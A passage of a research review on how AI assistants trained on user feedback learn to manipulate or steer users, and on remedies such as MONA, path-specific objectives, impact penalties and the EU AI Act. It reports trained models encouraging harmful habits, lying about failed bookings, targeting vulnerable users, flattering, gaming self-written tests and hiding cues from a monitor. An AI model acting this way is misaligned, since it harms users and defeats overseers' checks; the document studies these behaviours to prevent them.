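Even a simulator trained on real messages may be unreliable when the assistant starts to manipulate users, because its data come mostly from conversations with ordinary assistants. Dezfouli and colleagues warned of the same problem with their adversaries. If the simulator is easier to manipulate than people are, the assistant may learn tactics that fail on real users. If it is harder to manipulate, training may not reward manipulation, and the assistant may look safe in simulated tests even though manipulation would work on real users. Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator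 has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, and they suggest retraining it repeatedly.

Training on real users, as Cursor does, avoids the problem of transfer, but any steering the assistant learns has already worked on people. Cursor noticed from a falling share of interactions with edits that Composer was asking unnecessary questions, and changed the reward. Most of these interactions are still short, and Cursor plans to train on longer ones.

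## What is known about assistants steering their users

Experiments with simulated users can show that a training reward produces manipulation, and experiments with people can show that an assistant is able to change what they think or choose. Neither shows that an assistant in everyday use has learned to steer its users. To show that, researchers would have to compare an assistant before and after training on real users' responses and find that it had learned to change what those users did later.

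### Training on simulated ratings

In the central training experiment, Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. In each round the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs-down. They then trained the model to reply more as it had in the best conversations and less as it had in the worst, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

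They chose four settings in which they expected manipulation to earn high ratings:

| Setting | What the user brings | Exchanges | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy** | A strong wish to continue a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| **Booking** | A request for a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
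| **Advice** | Doubt about whether to try something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| **Politics** | A political opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks for approval to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained assistant calls this a "temporary loan" and praises her for being proactive.

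Some of this behavior is harmful but is adapting to users rather than steering them. The therapy and politics conversations last for one exchange, and the users arrive wanting approval and reward the assistant for giving it. An assistant that gives it is playing a best response to a fixed preference.

The advice setting is different because the simulated user decides partway through the conversation whether to do the harmful thing. Users who do it have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the assistant got higher ratings by changing the user's decision. The booking assistant also steered users. When it could not make a booking, it tried to make the user stop wanting one by asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

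Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the setup is unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and harmful choices do not reliably improve people's moods. The experiment is strong evidence that training will produce manipulative tactics when users' ratings reward them, but it does not show how often real users' ratings reward such tactics.

The study also provides little evidence about steering over many turns. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve. That prediction follows from the incentive, but their experiment did not confirm it.

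### Picking out the users who can be manipulated

Most people would probably not give high ratings to a therapist who encouraged their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still advising the others properly.

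Suppose a gameable user rates encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while anyone else rates them 2 and 8. Encouragement then gets a higher average rating only if the chance that the user is gameable is above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are gameable, the assistant needs a clue about 59 times as common among them as among everyone else to reach that threshold.

In the 2% experiment, the assistant could easily identify gameable users because it could read a profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Follow-up experiments used less obvious clues, but half of their users were gameable, so the assistant needed much weaker evidence. In one, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The assistant learned which colour to look for, and did so faster than it had learned to look for gullible users. The researchers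 suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a model more careful at first.

Another follow-up is more relevant to steering over several turns, because both kinds of user began with the same message and the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Like the robot that turns the table to find out how adaptable its partner is, the assistant used the conversation to learn which kind of user it had. The experiment does not show whether it chose its first reply for that purpose.

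### Adding safety data or a judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the manipulation. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, a form of steering that was harder to recognise than the lie.

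The judge detected most of the harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings, yet the assistant still learned to give them. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the judge had accepted, but its replies became more harmful than those in its training data. In the booking and advice settings, the judge often missed the problem.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy assistant to write out its reasoning before it replied. The assistant nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's good, sometimes while planning to deceive them. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But it suggests that a developer who reads it may find a reassuring explanation for a manipulative reply.

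### Checks on the result

The same team found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, and in early runs with another training method. The result is therefore not limited to one small model or one training method.

Independent evidence is more limited. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) uses a similar set-up, with 50 therapy scenarios and varying proportions of biased users, but it measures something somewhat different, which is how the trained assistant does on a general test of deception. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study supports the claim that people's ratings can reward deception, but misleading an evaluator about one answer is a narrower skill than changing what a user does next.

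### Changing people's decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 233 people to test whether an AI assistant can influence its users. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations about either purchases or emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant and rated them again.

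One group of participants had a neutral assistant that tried to help them. A second group had an assistant with a hidden aim to move them toward a harmful option. A third group had an assistant with the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people changed their choice after the conversation.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
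|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases: switched to a harmful option** | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Purchases: switched to the best option** | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| **Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option** | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Emotional problems: switched to the best option** | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The differences in harmful switches correspond to a Cohen's h of 0.64 to 0.68. This statistic compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

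h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral assistant. Those give an h of only about 0.54, so the table's figures, which come from the results section, are probably correct.

Giving the model a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so a model with a hidden aim apparently doesn't need to be taught them. When it had the list, it used pleasant tactics more often than unpleasant ones. In emotional conversations, it used "pleasure induction" in 46% of its replies and guilt in 5%.

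Most participants did not seem to mind. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of people called the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Of the people whose assistant had only the hidden aim, 13% mentioned signs of hidden motives without being asked about them, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either manipulative assistant.

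In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. Participants readily noticed commercial bias and invasions of privacy, but they often missed flattery and politeness or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some who did recognise manipulation accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting or convenient.

Sabour and colleagues' trial is good evidence that an assistant can change people's choices within a conversation. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The choices were hypothetical, each combination of topic and assistant had only about 39 people, and there was no comparison group that decided without an AI. The neutral assistant was helping people toward the best option, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. The researchers gave the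 manipulative assistants their goal, so the trial cannot show that an assistant would learn such a goal in training.

### Out-persuading experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading language models with people who persuade others for a living or for sport. The study covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

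The models moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They also beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional fundraisers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.1 points after the debaters had eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the models and see what the models would have said in their place.

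The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as little and as slowly as a person, and the two then had the same effect. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half.

The AI appears to have won by supplying more information, not by planning several turns ahead. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, though the conversations were nearly equal in length (6.5 and 6.4 turns). The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims barely correlated with their sense that the other party had made things up (r = 0.05).

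The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. On average, people who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, in most cases about ten months after the policy conversations and four and a half months after the donation request. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

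Fading limits the harm from one conversation but does less to weaken the incentive in training. A reward given at the end of a conversation would count the whole 12.9 points, including the 11 that later disappeared. An assistant that talks to someone every day could also renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase it.

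This is the strongest evidence that AI can influence people through text, and it includes a real, if small, decision about money. As in Sabour and colleagues' trial, however, the researchers told the models what to aim for. The models also argued openly for a position, which is ordinary persuasion unless they lied or hid something relevant.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

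OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on sycophancy*, explaining that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

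Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI lets a small number of users try the new model and measures their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they use it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the results from users were favourable. Because the model had been trained partly on the same kind of feedback, the user test was poorly suited to revealing that it had learned to please people too much.

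The episode is good evidence that training on real users' feedback can make a widely used assistant flatter them, although OpenAI made several changes at once and was cautious about the cause. It is weak evidence of steering, because flattery can get an immediate thumbs-up whether or not it changes what the user does next, so a myopic objective would encourage it too.

OpenAI planned to respond by giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should make empty praise less rewarding if users get tired of it. But long-term satisfaction also depends on what users come to want and expect, so the new objective can also reward an assistant for influencing those wants and expectations.

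### Real conversations in which people gave up their own judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025 for signs of harmful influence. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for users who handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

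Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Milder risks were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

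Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

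When a conversation carried a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. For example, a user might mention a suspicion of being followed, hear the assistant confirm it and then describe a larger conspiracy. There was less escalation in conversations about moral judgements and personal decisions, where users mostly kept asking questions and accepting the answers.

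The escalating conversations could be the result of steering, since each reply affects what the user believes next. They could also come from an assistant that simply agrees with every message, if the user follows each agreement with a bolder claim. It would be evidence of steering if the assistant gave up some approval now to get more later, or stopped encouraging the belief once encouragement no longer affected later messages. Sharma and colleagues observed single conversations and did not vary the assistant's behaviour, so they could not test this.

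Their study does show that users' ratings could reward the problem. Among more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people had acted against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret. Users who don't notice that they have been misled will not warn the developer, and may even rate the assistant highly.

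Anthropic's training may not have had this effect. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts that invited harmful replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. A preference model predicts which reply people would prefer, and developers use it as a training reward. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as replies chosen at random, so the reward did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour on these prompts. The model scored single replies, so the test does not cover rewards for whole conversations.

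Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different group of users may have been leaving ratings. The study is good evidence that some people let an assistant replace their own judgement, and that they often approve at the time, but it does not show that Claude had learned to cause this.

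### Tests for manipulation

Developers cannot rely on general safety tests to detect whether an assistant manipulates people. When Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often barely differed from the original model's. The therapy assistant that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Models trained with extra safety data even looked safer than before, although the therapy assistant among them still encouraged harmful behaviour.

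Targeted manipulation is easy to miss even with a test designed for it. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them. A larger sample would include some vulnerable users, but their results would hardly affect the average. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, where the clues that trigger the behaviour will appear. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders do not have those conversations.

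OpenAI's checks before the GPT-4o release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company had told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

More specific tests now include DarkBench, described by Shi and colleagues, which checks language models for behaviours such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands. Another language model judges the replies, so the test can show that a reply has a manipulative form but not whether people would notice it or be influenced by it. The title of *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading models in several environments, suggests that a model's behaviour in one task is an unreliable guide to its behaviour in another.

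## Ways to limit steering, and what each costs

Tests can find manipulation only after training has produced it, but developers can also try to prevent it by changing what training rewards or what an agent may do. These changes usually limit useful steering too, because it works by the same means as harmful steering. In the two-convention example, steering earns each party 14 points instead of 10, so a remedy that stops it leaves each party with 4 fewer points.

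### Planning one step at a time

A purely myopic agent plays A for as long as its partner does, so it forgoes the 4 points. It may also be useless at ordinary work. In Overcooked, players score only when someone delivers the soup, so a cook that counts only the reward for its next action has no reason to fetch an onion.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the foresight while removing the reward for later effects. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that

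maximises r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a),

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

Suppose the overseer knows the partner's switching rule and sets its approval of each move to the most the agent could still earn afterward. In the first of ten rounds, playing B earns the agent 0 now and leaves up to 14 to earn later, while playing A earns 1 now and leaves up to 12. B therefore scores 14 and A scores 13, so the agent steers and gets the full 14 points. An overseer who thinks the partner will never change gives both moves an approval of 9, so the agent plays A for the extra point now. MONA therefore allows only the steering that the overseer expects to be worthwhile.

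The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, through steps that work only in combination. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that made the second step easy. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

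In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher because it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor did not notice the hints.

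The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often agents cheated, using the original team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

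These experiments involved no people, but one variation on the loan task comes close to steering. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a trial run, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the decision. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Approval that depends on results therefore brings back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove. CollabLLM's reward has the same problem because it comes from simulated conversations. Under MONA, an overseer would instead have to predict that a clarifying question will help.

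A good overseer is also hard to build. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid game with a simple learned one. The best agent did not cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, so it had few chances to cheat. These were short pilot runs, mostly one per setting, so longer training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

MONA does not prevent flattery within a single reply. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval, who may be the user. The definition of a step matters too, because the Stackelberg cars planned for only one encounter at a time and still made drivers brake. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on today's systems because it also rules out good strategies that overseers don't understand, and they think better monitoring is enough for these systems. Passing a plate by leaving it on the counter might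 have been one of those strategies, since no recorded player had done it.

### Removing the reward for changing the partner

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let the agent plan as far ahead as it likes but give it no credit for certain effects. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by changing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. In a causal diagram, an action can affect later reward along two paths:

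action → ordinary state → reward

action → delicate state → reward

During training, the method removes the second path by scoring each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have after a default action.

In the paper's simplest test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 and the long way is worth 1, but a person blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent takes the long way, because its training scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. It doesn't try to move the person, but it will take the short way if the person falls in for some other reason.

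If the partner's strategy is the delicate state in the two-convention example, the agent evaluates B as if the partner would keep playing A, so it plays A and earns 10, as a myopic agent does. But in the kitchen it could still fetch onions for a soup it will deliver much later.

The drawback depends on what the designer treats as delicate. If only the partner's strategy is delicate, the agent still earns credit for leaving a plate beside a cook who always uses the nearest one. It also earns credit for blocking the onions while the block lasts, but none for teaching the cook to avoid them afterwards. A car may still merge in front of another driver, because the driver brakes in response to the car's position without changing strategy. To prevent that, the designer would have to treat the driver's speed as delicate too. The car would then plan as if nobody ever made room for it, which is how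 the overly defensive cars behaved.

With an assistant, it is harder to decide what should count as delicate. If everything in the user's mind does, a tutor gets no reward for teaching, and an assistant that learns from ratings gets no reward at all, because a rating comes from the user's mind. A narrower choice would protect only decisions that the user has not asked for help with. The assistant that talked users out of booking would then get no reward for doing so.

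The designer also needs to know how the delicate state would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the designer generally cannot learn this from experiments alone beyond a single step, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. For an assistant, that means a simulator of users, which may be least reliable when the assistant starts to manipulate people.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence its partner does not remove the influence. In a simulated recommender system, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if unintended influence is mostly harmless.

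### Penalising departures from the default course

A penalty can cover influence whether or not the agent gains from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

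In the two-convention example, let d be 1 whenever the partner plays B. Steering then earns the agent 14 − 7β over ten rounds, compared with 10 without steering, so the agent stops steering once β is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If B gave each player 5, β would have to be above 3.57. A moderate penalty therefore prevents steering only when the gains from it are small.

However, a penalty on change takes only the agent's gains into account. With β = 1, the agent would not lead its partner to a convention that pays each of them 2, but it would lead it to one that pays the agent 4 and the partner 0.5. The courteous car avoids this by penalising the other driver's loss instead of any change in what they do. If B pays the agent 2 and the partner 0.5, the agent gains 4 by steering and the partner loses 6.5, so a weight above about 0.62 on the partner's loss is enough to stop it. That penalty would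 still allow steering that benefits both. But the designer has to know what the partner wants, which a penalty on change does not require.

Choosing the baseline is harder than writing the formula, and Krakovna and colleagues show problems with the obvious choices. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In their example, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. An assistant with this baseline would try to keep its users' opinions as they were.

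If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt then has a reason to put it back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Similarly, a tutor that has collected its reward after an exam would have a reason to make the student forget the material.

A third option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the agent's reason to undo things, but it misses delayed effects unless the designer also projects the results of acting and of doing nothing into later rounds. In the two-convention example, the third B move changes the partner for all seven remaining rounds, so a penalty based only on the next round would be far too small.

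It isn't clear what "doing nothing" means for an assistant, because without it the user might have asked a friend, used a search engine or dropped the question. An assistant that only adapts is not a safe baseline either, since it might adapt to a user's false belief by agreeing with it.

In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues list a few kinds of preference change that they trust, such as the change under random recommendations, and treat large departures from these as suspect. They accept that this will penalise some harmless systems, but it also covers recommenders with no incentive to manipulate. By their measure, the myopic recommender did 40% worse than the one they had trained with a penalty for such departures.

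### Open advice and consent

An agent can also tell its partner what it recommends and why, instead of arranging the situation to steer the partner's choice. When both want the same thing, this may have no downside and can work better than silent steering, as in the two-convention example.

Openness weakens an agent's influence most when that influence depends on people misjudging the agent. The robot that kept people unsure whether it would avoid them would lose much of its influence, and so would the trustee MAX. Openness would also weaken some useful influence. A robot arm that announced every exaggerated lag would probably teach less, because people could discount what they saw. But the merging car would lose no influence, since a driver who knows exactly what it is doing still has to brake.

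For AI assistants, Shi and colleagues suggest that regulators require companies to disclose persuasive intent, commercial ties and the fact that the system is an AI. Disclosing that it is an AI is probably the least useful of the three. Krook cites an experiment in which some people took a chatbot for a human even though it had identified itself as a machine, and users can't infer an assistant's aims from knowing that it is a machine. A notice that the assistant earns a commission on certain phones would at least give a buyer a reason to check its advice.

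The persuasion trials described earlier do not show how much such a notice would help, because Sabour and colleagues hid the assistant's aim from everyone, and Hackenburg and colleagues told nobody whether they were talking to an AI. A direct test would give two groups the same assistant with the same aim and tell only one group about the aim. An assistant that is open about its aim can still make false claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' models did while arguing openly for a position.

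Disclosure has a more basic limit when steering comes from training, because a company can disclose only the aims it knows about and may not know what the agent has learned. For example, nobody told the booking assistant to talk people out of their trips.

Consent requires more than disclosure. Franklin and colleagues propose that a decision is informed only if the person understands it, has accurate information, has not been manipulated and understands how the AI is influencing them. A person's decision to let a tutor or a robot arm change how they act could meet this standard. Drivers who share a road with an autonomous car have no such opportunity to consent, and its passengers' consent does not cover them.

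### Rewarding long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Its reward would depend on results that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal. Users would decide whether to turn it on and which role it plays: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

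In support, they cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI systems but were no better off for it, and in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. A reward based on later results could reflect the harm done by the therapy assistant that Williams and colleagues trained. The pharmacist who sells stolen medicine might rate the assistant highly that day, but a follow-up a month later would probably show the damage.

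The main objection is that a longer horizon gives the agent more time to benefit from steering, as in the two-convention example. Carroll and colleagues warn of this incentive in recommenders trained for long-term engagement. Well-being is a better target than engagement, but measures of it often rely on self-reports. Someone may report less regret because they chose well or because the assistant convinced them they had. They may also seem to progress faster if the assistant persuades them to aim lower.

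Developers could reduce steering by recording a person's goals in advance and judging the assistant by results it cannot talk them into, such as whether they have paid off a debt. This leaves out much of what matters, and holding people to their initial goals can prevent them from changing their minds. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that results that arrive late provide little feedback and a lot of noise, so training tends to fall back on whatever is easy to measure.

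MONA suggests a compromise in which overseers, such as experienced counsellors, could judge each reply by its likely effect on the user's life, without training ever using the actual outcome. The assistant would be rewarded for advice that looks wise in advance and would gain nothing from changing the user in ways the overseers had not foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues also prefer foresight to a proposal that would reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated results of a reply, because feedback based on results can reward multi-step hacking. The drawback of relying on foresight is that the assistant learns little about well-being that its overseers don't already know.

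If the mode is optional, a person who wants encouragement for a harmful habit may leave it off, and requiring it would be the paternalism that the proposal tries to avoid.

### Legal and company rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a). Franklin and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, which is similar to the final text. It sets four conditions, and a system falls under the ban only if it meets all of them:

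1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is likely to.

Neither kitchen tactic comes close to meeting the four conditions, because nobody suffers significant harm. The merging car may be dangerous, but it forces drivers to brake without impairing their judgement, so traffic law suits it better. The robot that keeps people unsure of its aims might be covered if its behaviour made serious collisions likely. MAX deceived its investors over sums too small to count as significant harm, but a financial adviser that used the same tactic on someone's savings could well meet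 all four conditions.

The assistant that left out risks so that more users would do something harmful is the strongest candidate for the ban. The booking assistant's false claims were deceptive, but a missed dinner is not significant harm. A court would also have to decide what "purposefully" means when a system has learned a tactic that no developer intended. Franklin and colleagues favour a behavioural test of intent, under which a developer could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody had planned the tactic.

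Slow influence is harder to cover. Krook accepts that the Act applies to significant harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will protect people from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could deepen someone's depression over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Franklin and colleagues find a related gap in the ban's focus on behaviour, since a system could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later. They propose that the ban also prohibit the purposeful manipulation of preferences. This would cover more cases, but regulators would have to distinguish manipulation from the ordinary ways that tutors, news sites and friends change what people want.

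A developer can hold its own models to a stricter standard than the law and act before anyone has suffered significant harm. To do this, it needs to measure manipulative behaviour as well as the damage it causes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they change people's beliefs and behaviour. The paper extends tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model and under its Frontier Safety Framework, and its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. A company rule against manipulative tactics could apply even when the tactics fail, whereas the European ban depends on how they affect people's decisions.
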